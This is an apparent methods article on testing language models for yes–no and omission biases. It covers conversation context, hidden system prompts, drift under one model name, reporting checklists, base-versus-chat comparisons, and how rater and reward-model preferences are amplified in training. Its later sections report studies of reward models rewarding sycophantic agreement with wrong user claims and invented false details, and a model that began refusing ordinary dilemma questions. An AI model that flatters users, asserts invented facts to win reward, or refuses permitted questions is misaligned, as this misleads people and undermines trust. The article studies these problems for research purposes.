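If a tester asks several questions in one conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in its context and can influence later ones. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, keeping earlier ratings in context made the runs diverge. In some runs, the ratings rose in proportion to the amount of money, while in others almost any gain received nearly the same rating. An early rating may have set the scale for the rest of the run.

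Ratings from a single run are not separate observations if the model's earlier answers stay in context. The direction of the distortion is hard to predict. With its answer to "do you approve?" in context, a model may answer "do you oppose?" consistently, which would hide a bias that users in separate conversations would encounter. But a string of "no" answers could also make another "no" more likely.

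Starting a new conversation for every question solves the problem, and Huang did this throughout. If the model will be used in long conversations, the test should include them, with the questions in random order and each whole conversation counting as one observation.

### Instructions the tester did not write

A model may also receive text that the tester never sees. Developers and applications often add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. Huang intercepted the requests from several command-line coding programs. By default, the one for Claude added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools. The test question in the same request had 1,295 characters. With everything optional switched off, the program still added about 500 characters.

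The effect of this extra text seems to depend on the model. Huang compared answers collected through such programs with answers to direct requests. With reasoning off, the share of readable answers differed by 41 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 and by 0.1 points for Sonnet 4.6. Haiku 4.5's overall yes–no bias also differed by 0.23. The two sets of answers came from different dates, so changes in the models may explain part of these differences.

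A correction calculated for one model therefore can't be applied to another. Testers should send requests directly through the developer's programming interface (API) and save exactly what they send. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used the public websites at their default settings, which makes the study hard to repeat exactly. However, a company testing its own product should include the product's system prompt, because customers use that version.

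### Models that change under the same name

Most testers reach commercial models over the internet, and the service can change between requests. Anthropic says in its documentation that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but that the surrounding software, including safety filters and the request-routing system, can change and cause "minor differences".

Huang found larger differences in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by sending it matching questions seven weeks apart, in June and August 2026. With reasoning off, a measure of how strongly the order of the options affected the answer shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while the overall lean toward "no" was −0.273 both times. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned in 59% of trials in June and in none in August. By August it had also started refusing the questions about the vet. The drop in the order effect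 was measured on only 11 groups of matched questions, so its exact size is uncertain, and Huang couldn't identify the cause.

A tester who had tracked only the lean toward "no" would have concluded that nothing had changed. Drift can also create a false effect. If a tester runs all the "yes or no" prompts in June and all the "no or yes" prompts in August, any change in the model will look like an effect of option order. Running the conditions in random order over the whole period prevents this. Huang collected the data one question form at a time, so the main study can't rule out drift within a configuration.

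Repeating a fixed set of prompts at the end of a study helps testers detect drift. Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to 97.5% of identical prompts after four weeks, and Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% after two. Luna repeated only 85.6% of its answers after three to 14 days, but its average stance moved by 0.001, so its individual answers were evidently more random. Testers should therefore compare averages as well as individual answers before concluding that a model has changed.

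### What a report should state

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, introduces GUIDE-LLM, a standard form for studies of this kind. According to GUIDE-LLM's *Expert panel* page, 80 researchers from fields including psychology, economics and machine learning developed it. On the form, researchers describe briefly and specifically how they used each model, with separate entries for models that served different purposes. A study in which one model answers dilemmas and another classifies the answers would need two sets of entries. Researchers write "N/A" where an item doesn't apply and submit the completed form with the paper.

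The report also has to state how widely its claims apply. The checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) begins by asking whether any main result depends on a model's behaviour generalising. A paper can answer "no" if it claims only that a model behaved in a certain way at a certain time. Saying that a model *has* a bias goes further, because it implies that the behaviour will recur. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming the findings that most need checking on other models or later versions.

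The entries below, for an invented study, cover the points that most affect a test for bias.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Full model identifier; temperature 1; reasoning set to low, with a median of 0 reasoning tokens |
| Access and dates | Direct API requests with no system prompt, 3–9 September, conditions in random order |
| Items | 24 dilemmas, 12 of them new, with full texts attached |
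| Requests | 8 wordings × 5 repeats per dilemma (960 requests), each in a new conversation |
| Missing answers | 31 refusals, 28 of them on two dilemmas; 4 unreadable answers |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval based on differences between dilemmas |
| Check for drift | 100 prompts sent again after four weeks: 96 answers unchanged, average bias changed by 0.01 |
| Scope of the claim | This model, in September, on dilemmas of this kind |

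Researchers should publish the model's full responses as well as the coded answers. Nobody could have discovered from a spreadsheet of "yes", "no" and "missing" that 2,399 of Sonnet 4.6's responses coded as "missing" were clear answers.

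## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

To find out whether fine-tuning caused a bias, a tester gives the same items to a base model and to the chat model made from it, measures the bias in each, and subtracts. For the yes–no bias b in a flip pair:

change = b(chat model) − b(base model)

Suppose a chat model endorses a course of action 20% of the time when "yes" means endorsing it and 50% of the time when "no" means endorsing it. The base model's rates are 45% and 55%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a bias of −0.30 for the chat model and −0.10 for the base model, so fine-tuning changed the bias by −0.20.

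Finding a clear bias in the chat model but not in the base model does not show that fine-tuning created it, because the change between the two models could still be zero. For example, if the estimates are −0.30 ± 0.15 for the chat model and −0.10 ± 0.15 for the base model, and they are independent, the change is −0.20 ± 0.21. Testing both models on the same items usually narrows this interval, because the tester can calculate the change for each item and base the interval on how much those changes vary.

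The two models also have to differ only in fine-tuning. Marks and Vollberg's base model rated gains more strongly than losses, but they had no chat model of the same size to subtract this difference from.

### A base model that ignores the question

A base model can score zero because it isn't responding to the question, which is the main problem with this design. Each hypothetical model below answered two flip pairs, one about an easy dilemma and one about a closely balanced dilemma.

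| Model | Easy dilemma: p₊, p₋ | Close call: p₊, p₋ | Average bias | Stance on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Follows the content | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0 | +0.90 and +0.10 |

Both models have a bias of zero, but only the second has shown any judgement that a bias could distort. If the first is a base model and its chat version has a bias of −0.30, fine-tuning may have taught the model to lean toward "no", or it may have taught the model to answer questions, which exposed a lean it already had.

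The stance column suggests the check. A model that follows the content will take different positions on different dilemmas and rank them in roughly the same order when the wording changes. Huang calculates a statistic from the ratings that measures how well a single randomly chosen wording preserves this order. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the chat models. A base model with a value near zero fails the check, and comparing it with its fine-tuned version is uninformative.

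The tester can make the check quicker by adding some easy questions, half with "yes" as the sensible answer and half with "no". A base model that gets about half of them right is guessing or giving the same answer every time.

A base model can pass this test and still follow the content too weakly for a fair comparison. The invented model from earlier had a pull toward "no" of m = −0.4 and a slight preference of θ = 0.1 for the greater-good course. With s = 0.3, which turns small preferences into fairly firm answers, its bias was −0.57. With s = 3, p₊ = 0.48 and p₋ = 0.54, so the bias is only −0.07. Fine-tuning that only made the model's answers firmer would therefore make the measured bias about eight times as large without changing the underlying pull.

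A change of that size in s is speculative, but s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across Huang's finished chat models, all at the same temperature. The tester can detect such a change by checking whether the stance grew along with the bias. In the example, the stance goes from 0.02 to 0.11 as the bias goes from −0.07 to −0.57, so both grow severalfold. If fine-tuning had added a new pull toward "no", the bias would have grown much more than the stance. Someone asking for advice would get the same contradictory answers in both cases, but removing every suspicious example from the fine-tuning data would fix only a pull that fine-tuning had added.

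Base models can pass these checks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well base and fine-tuned models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 families predicted people's responses in psychology experiments. The base models predicted them better, which they could not have done by answering at random. However, as The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* explains, each record in that dataset covers a participant's full run through an experiment. A base model continuing such a record has much more context than one given a single dilemma.

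### Prompts and ways of reading the answer

A chat model is trained with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A base model has usually had little or no training on these markers, so the tester needs another way to show that an answer should come next. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" where the answer belongs. The tester can also put a few answered questions first, so that the base model continues the pattern. These examples can introduce a bias themselves. If three out of four have the answer "no", the model may answer "no" again. The examples should therefore have equal numbers of each answer and cover a topic unrelated to the test.

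If the base model gets the plain format and the chat model gets its own markers, the comparison mixes the effects of fine-tuning and format. Running the chat model in both formats separates them.

| | Plain "Q:/A:" format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.10 | unreliable |
| Chat model | −0.15 | −0.30 |

In this invented case, fine-tuning changed the bias by −0.05 in the shared format, and the chat format accounts for the other −0.15. Users get the chat format as part of the product, so −0.30 is the right figure for the product. That figure can't establish what training did to the model's parameters, at least until someone has tested the base model in a comparable format.

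The tester must also choose between letting the model write an answer and reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Generated text shows what a user would see, but a base model may respond to a question with another question. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues had this problem in *Instructed to Bias* (2023), so they scored their base models by the probability of each permitted answer and read the fine-tuned models' answers from their text.

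Comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers always produces a result, even when the model is unlikely to give any of them. If a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.03, "no" has 60% of the total for the two words, but the model was 95% likely to write something else. The tester should report the combined probability of the permitted answers and treat items where it is very low as missing.

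Some answers are also likely regardless of the question. To correct for this, Itzhak and colleagues compared each answer's probability after the full prompt with its probability after only the word "Answer:". This makes sense for a choice between "Option 1" and "Option 2", but in a test of yes–no bias it could remove part of what the tester wants to measure, which is a tendency to say "no" regardless of the question. Correcting only the base model could create an apparent effect of fine-tuning. Testers should therefore treat both models the same way, preferably by using the raw probabilities at temperature 1. If the chat model reasons before it answers, the tester can't use the probability of its first word and has to compare generated text or switch the reasoning off.

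### Llama 3.1 as a base model, a chat model and Centaur

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues tested for omission bias and yes–no bias in three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat model showed strong omission and yes–no biases and that the other two did not.

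Centaur's training data came from 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10.7 million choices, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). The model received each experiment as text and was scored on how well it predicted the participants' responses, not the surrounding instructions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) sorts the experiments into decision-making, memory, learning from examples, two kinds of repeated-choice task, and a miscellaneous group.

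Centaur had further training but did not develop the biases, so their source is more likely to be something particular to chatbot training than further training in general. Comparing only the base and chat models could not distinguish these explanations. A base model may answer randomly, and so show no bias, because it doesn't understand that it is supposed to choose. This is less likely for Centaur, whose training consisted of reading tasks and choosing. The Decoder reports that Centaur also predicts people's behaviour well on tasks that were not in its training, so it evidently follows the content of at least some new experiments.

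Centaur is an imperfect control. Few of its training experiments are likely to have resembled a dilemma about assisted suicide, so it may not have understood these stories even though it predicts well elsewhere. It also learned to imitate people, who showed little yes–no bias in these experiments, and this may be why it avoided the lean toward "no". A stricter control would be a model fine-tuned on question-and-answer data that involves neither human choices nor chatbot-style responses, such as arithmetic or trivia.

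People have omission bias, so a good imitation of them should favour inaction somewhat, though less than the chat model does. If Centaur had no omission bias, that would count against it as a model of people and raise the suspicion that it wasn't following the dilemmas. Huang cites a public archive with the study's data and code, so anyone can check whether the base model's and Centaur's answers varied sensibly from one dilemma to another.

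Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what "the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot" had induced the biases. If the base model's answers followed the content, the study supports that statement for fine-tuning as a whole. It cannot separate the effect of human feedback from that of instruction tuning, which Llama's chat version also went through. A few thousand examples of an assistant advising against drastic steps could be enough to teach caution. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that few open models are available at several stages of training, but it lists variants of Llama 3.1 among them, so repeating Study 4 at each stage looks feasible.

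### Decoys, certain prizes and believable conclusions

*Instructed to Bias* had examined the same causal question for three other biases. Its models (versions of GPT-3, T5 and Mistral 7B, plus GPT-4) are now outdated, as they all date from 2023 or earlier. The paper remains useful because it reports its base models' scores, which show how much the trap matters.

The decoy effect is a change of preference caused by adding an option that nobody should want. For example, one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone, at $440 with a rating of 50, is worse than the second on both price and quality, but better than the first on quality. Adding it makes people more likely to buy the second.

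The certainty effect is an extra preference for guaranteed outcomes. Given a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, most people choose the larger prize. If both chances are four times as high, the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Many people then switch to the smaller prize, even though the ratio between the two chances is the same.

Belief bias is letting the plausibility of a conclusion affect a judgement of its logic. An example is accepting the argument "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. Therefore some diamonds are transparent." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which is easier to see when the same argument is about "zint", "thade" and "snaff". Itzhak and colleagues measure how much more often a model is right when the conclusion's plausibility favours the correct answer than when the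 words are made up. They calculate this score separately for valid and invalid arguments.

Every score in the study is the share of target answers when the biasing feature is present minus the share when it is absent. Positive values match the human bias.

| Model | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
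| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and human feedback introduce or amplify these biases. The GPT-3 results in the table could also be explained by DaVinci answering without regard to the content of the options or arguments. They noticed that in the decoy test DaVinci nearly always chose the last option. Since they used every order of the options, a model that always chooses the last one picks the target half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three, which gives a score of −0.17. DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17. In the other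 tests, a model that ignores the content scores zero, and DaVinci scored 0.00, 0.00 and 0.04. These scores are therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 lacked the biases before fine-tuning. Consistent with this explanation, the GPT-3 models' belief bias rose along with their accuracy on the logic problems.

Mistral is a better test. Its base version scored 0.03 and −0.05 on the two decoy tests. Ignoring the content would also have given it −0.17 on both, so it was probably avoiding the decoy as a sensible buyer would. After instruction tuning alone, its belief scores rose from 0.01 and 0.05 to 0.26 and 0.31.

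The prompt format can greatly affect the measured bias, as it did for the certainty effect in Mistral. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the tests with a few answered examples before each question, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. The base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the fine-tuned model's score without examples. The fine-tuned model's score also rose, so a gap may have remained, but the original comparison greatly understated the base model's bias. The examples lowered Mistral-Instruct's belief and decoy scores. The other base models' scores stayed low with examples.

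The only information about human feedback comes from comparing DaVinci-002, which had instruction tuning, with DaVinci-003, which added reinforcement learning from human feedback. The certainty score rose from 0.24 for DaVinci-002 to 0.67 for DaVinci-003, while the belief scores rose much less. With one answered example before the question, DaVinci-003's certainty score fell to 0.43. The comparison can suggest what human feedback did but can't measure it, because OpenAI did not publish the full details of how the two models differ.

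A negative score can also mislead. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 with an expensive target because it already chose the expensive option nearly 100% of the time without a decoy. Adding the decoy could hardly raise that rate, and sometimes led the model to choose an even more expensive and worse product instead.

### Swapping the tuning data

A single before-and-after comparison covers only one run of one training recipe. The order of the examples and some of the starting values are random, so another run on the same data would produce a slightly different model. The bias might also depend on the base model as much as on the data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the effects of both randomness and the base model.

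The researchers started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had originally used Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, producing 12 models. They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, using 1,000 test cases for most of them.

For some biases, one run scored near zero and another run on the same data with a different seed scored much higher. Averages over three seeds were steadier, but their correlation with the scores of the developers' original fine-tuned models was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Chance isn't the only reason for the mismatch, because the retraining used a method that needs less compute and, for Flan, a smaller sample of the data. Still, a bias that appears in one chat model and not in its base model could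 be partly due to chance in that training run, and Study 4's single Llama pair can't rule this out.

To compare the influence of the base model and the instruction data, the researchers treated each model's bias scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were 11% closer to one another than to the rest. Models with the same instruction data were 4% closer, and random groups were 1% closer. On two biases where OLMo and T5 had originally differed, the direction of the bias also mostly depended on the base model. The three types of grouping ranked in the same order for fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B from other developers.

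Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come primarily from pretraining. Their results are good evidence that pretraining has more influence than fine-tuning, but the 11% difference is modest. Grouping by base model also scored only 0.10 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1. The two factors leave most of the differences between models' biases unexplained. "Pretraining" here also includes every other difference between the two base models, such as their architecture and size.

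Their conclusion seems to contradict *Instructed to Bias*, but the scores before and after fine-tuning are compatible with both.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo base | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OLMo fine-tuned | −0.13 | −0.32 | 0.53 |
| T5 base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5 fine-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Five of the six base scores are near zero, and all six are further from zero after fine-tuning. So fine-tuning brought out the biases, but the base model had more influence than the tuning data on which biases appeared and in which direction. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves "latent" biases that show up in answers only later, like the invented model's bias toward "no", which had little effect until its answers became firmer. But the near-zero scores could equally mean that the base models weren't following the questions.

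The paper describes two of OLMo's biases as decreasing. That is correct for the signed scores, but a change from 0.04 to −0.32 is an increase in the size of the bias. The fine-tuned model was considerably less accurate on plausible valid arguments than on nonsense ones, the opposite of the human error. Averaging signed scores across models would largely cancel OLMo's −0.32 against T5's 0.50. These results apply only to instruction tuning, since none of the 12 models was trained on preference data.

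### Wordings that bias people, and typos

Results from Llama 2 suggest that fine-tuning doesn't simply make models more biased. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave base and chat models two versions of each survey question. Some changes between versions are known to shift people's answers. For example, changing "do you think this country is more united or more divided?" to "wouldn't you agree that it is more united?" invites acquiescence. Other changes in this group replace "not allowed" with "forbidden", reverse the options, or add or remove a middle or "don't know" option. A second group of changes, such as adding typos to some words or scrambling their letters, doesn't affect people's answers. There were 2,578 question pairs, and each model answered every question 50 times.

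The chat models, which had both instruction tuning and human-feedback training, reacted less than their base models to the wordings that bias people, especially the invitations to agree and the "forbidden" questions. The exception was removing the middle option from a scale, which affected the chat models more. The chat models also usually reacted more to typos and scrambled letters. Among the 29 settings where both versions shifted significantly, the chat model shifted more in 23, and its shifts were 81% larger on average.

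The trap can't explain the first result. The base models changed their answers when a question was worded to invite agreement, so they were responding to the wording. A model that answered at random or always picked "A" would not have changed its answers, because the relevant answer was option A in both wordings. Firmer answers can't explain both results either, because firmness alone should have changed the reactions to wording and to typos in the same direction.

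The chat models may have acquiesced less because they had acquired a lean toward "no", which would offset a tendency to agree. That would fit Study 4, but Tjuatja and colleagues' design can't test it, because "yes" always meant agreeing. Human-feedback training may instead have made the models steadier in this respect. In either case, shifting in the direction people do is different from being inconsistent in general, since the chat models became less like people but easier to sway with changes that shouldn't affect anyone's answers.

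Tjuatja and colleagues also tested Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning only, and saw no clear effect from that tuning. This might suggest that human feedback caused the differences between the base and chat models. However, Solar was tuned on different instruction data from the chat models, so it isn't an exact intermediate stage between the base and chat versions. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the results may not apply to newer models.

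### Which stage adds the bias

A few developers now release the copies of a model saved after each stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three base models with such releases: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. OLMo 2 goes through instruction tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Apertus goes through reinforcement learning before preference training, so the last stage is not the same in every model. OLMo 3 has separate versions for conversation ("Instruct") and step-by-step reasoning ("Think"), both trained from the same base model. A third version skips instruction tuning and goes straight to reinforcement learning.

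With these copies, the tester measures the bias after each stage and subtracts the result from the stage before. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used this method to measure a bias toward harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. In plain text, the bias was flat from the base model through instruction tuning, jumped at the preference stage, and didn't change in the final stage. When the test used the opening of a user's turn instead, the final stage increased the bias further, so which stages appear to contribute depends partly on the test format.

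The Think version of OLMo 3 went through the same kinds of stages but stayed near the base model's value throughout. Its preference data compared the work of stronger and weaker models on reasoning problems, while the Instruct data compared replies in conversations. This contrast suggests that the content of the comparisons produced the lean, rather than preference training itself. The two versions also differ in their instruction data, but the Instruct model showed no lean after instruction tuning. Parikh also found that the Instruct model's deference to a user's stated choice jumped at the preference stage.

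Preference training does not always rely on human judgments, however. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that GPT judged some of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for the 7B Instruct model, so a jump at this stage need not come from human raters' choices.

In Olmo 3 7B, bias kept growing after preference training ended. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* measured an overall share of bias of 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A tester who compared only the base and final models would have attributed that last rise to the earlier stages. The paper separates the total into two components, and the one that was already substantial in the base model stayed close to its original level throughout.

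The table shows where the evidence places the growth of each tendency.

| Tendency | Models compared | Stage at which it grew |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias and lean toward "no" | Llama 3.1 | Somewhere between base and chat model |
| Belief bias on invalid arguments | T5, Mistral 7B, OLMo-7B | Instruction tuning |
| Certainty effect | T5, Mistral 7B, OLMo-7B | No consistent growth: unclear in T5 and Mistral, reversed in OLMo |
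| Reaction to typos | Llama 2 | Between base and chat model, with no clear effect of instruction tuning alone |
| Agreement with a user's stated choice | Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B | Mainly instruction tuning in Tulu, preference training in OLMo |
| Lean toward harmless options | OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | Preference training on conversations |

The entry for omission bias and the lean toward "no" is the least precise, although these are the best-known examples of biases attributed to fine-tuning. The four-version roommate test would need little adaptation for use on the OLMo 3 copies. If the lean toward "no" appeared in the Instruct version at the preference stage and never in the Think version, the likely source would be comparisons between conversational replies. If it were already present after instruction tuning, the example answers used in that stage would be the place to look.

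## Tracing a bias to the raters and the reward model

If a bias toward "no" first appears when a model trains on preference data, the raters may have preferred "no", or the reward model may have learned something from their choices that they didn't intend. Training can turn a preference too small to notice among the raters into a strong bias in the model.

### How a 55% preference becomes 88%

With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the formula for a rater's choice is

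P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal outcome of training on these rewards with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the instruction-tuned one. In that outcome,

p(trained) ∝ p(start) × exp(r / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total gives probabilities that add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets the rewards dominate. (Shapira and colleagues write exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of this one.)

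Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the reward for "no" is 0.2 higher. Since σ(0.2) = 0.55, raters prefer "no" 55% of the time. The starting model gives each answer a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "no" by exp(0.2 / 0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%.

The multiplier equals the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, so a small β has a large effect. This table shows how often the trained model says "no" if it starts at 50%.

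| Raters preferring "no" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, and at any smaller value it exaggerates that split. The result also depends on the starting model. With a gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, a model that initially says "no" 1% of the time says it only 7% of the time after training. So training changes the answer most where the starting model was undecided.

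The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- The raters' choices follow the first formula, with the same rewards for every rater.
- The reward model learns the gap of 0.2 exactly.
- Training reaches the ideal outcome, whereas real training only approximates it.
- Every "no" answer has the same reward, and so does every "yes" answer.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The 88% therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the result for any particular model.

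The last assumption is the least realistic, since real answers contain more than one word. Suppose all "yes" answers have a reward of 0.1, while 90% of "no" answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have 0.5. "No" has the lower average reward, and raters prefer it in only 49% of comparisons. But with β = 0.1, training makes the few high-reward "no" answers so much more probable that a model that initially said "no" 50% of the time now says it 85% of the time. A tester who knows only how often raters prefer "no" can therefore wrongly predict that training will make "no" less common.

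Some systems use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and returning the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, not the size of the gap between them. If "no" always scored slightly higher than the alternative, a system whose model wrote "no" half the time would return it in 94% of cases when choosing from four answers, whether the gap was 0.2 or 0.002. Differences in quality between real answers would make the result less extreme.

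A reward gap in favor of "no" indicates a bias toward the word itself only if "no" has a similar advantage on the opposite question. The same condition applies to a model's answers.

### What raters choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that raters reward agreement. The researchers described each pair of answers in Anthropic's hh-rlhf helpfulness data by 23 features and fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater chose, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others equal. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features.

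But when a user is right, a good answer agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table compares the answers raters chose with the ones they rejected.

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | More minus less |
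|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In HH-RLHF, for example, the difference was +14.5 points for valid factual claims and +3.4 for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote on answers, is an exception. The difference there was +14.2 points for valid factual claims and +23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones, which is a concern for advice about personal conflicts.

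Training can amplify a weak preference among raters. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If agreement alone caused that preference, then under the formula with β = 0.1, a model that gave the more agreeable answer 50% of the time before training would give it 97% of the time afterward. The true effect is probably smaller, because agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

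Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a preference for certain words, which has little to do with the user's opinions. They had base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts, and listed the words that the chat version used more. "Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length on the same subject, one with many of the listed words and one with few. They recruited 400 English-speaking participants, mainly from Africa, to match the workers AI companies often hire, and asked them which abstract they preferred.

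The participants chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but their main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported significance comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%, the rate expected if people had no preference. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%.

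The word "nuanced" doesn't fit the explanation. When the abstract with more listed words contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out. In any case, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds by only about 2.6 at β = 0.1, far less than the eighty-fold rise in "nuanced". However, a preference between whole abstracts doesn't directly give a preference between single words.

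Bias may also come from shifts in a rater's own state, not just from who the raters are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for such biases, which a reward model could absorb in the same way.

### What reward models add

A reward model can have biases that its raters don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this with counterfactual answer pairs, which differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites helps separate the effect of the feature from the effect of rewriting. The study covered length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. Three people and four reward models judged every pair.

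On average, the correlation between how much of a feature an answer had and whether it was preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the reward models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time.

The reward models' training data suggests how this happened. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons, and the raters' choices don't directly show which quality they were rewarding. A bias toward "no" could arise similarly. If many users ask about bad ideas, such as stopping a medication without seeing a doctor, good answers will often begin with "no". A reward model could then learn to favour the word even if the raters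 cared only about the advice.

A reward model can also inherit bias from the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. A reward model could therefore favour "no" before it is trained on any comparisons.

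Newer reward models still have many biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top one in a standard ranking. On questions they could answer correctly on their own, the models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The four newer models did better overall than the oldest, but some penalised length so heavily that they scored short wrong answers higher than long correct ones.

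All five reward models also gave plain wrong answers higher rewards than wrong answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This counts against the idea that reward models favour anything that sounds careful. They may still favour cautious *advice*, since an answer like "no, don't do it" recommends caution without expressing doubt.

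These studies started with a list of suspected biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead had a language model propose possible biases from patterns in high-reward answers. Other models rewrote answers with and without each feature, and the program kept the features that raised the reward but made answers worse in the judgment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human judges. It then generated and tested variations on those features. Of 17 candidates that reached the final test on new prompts, 10 passed.

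The search found biases that few people would have thought to test for, such as a higher reward for answers with three spaces between words. It also led the researchers to test invented details. When users asked about events that never happened, adding plausible false details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the rater formula, raters would choose answers with the invented details about 93% of the time, whereas Claude chose them in 16% of comparisons.

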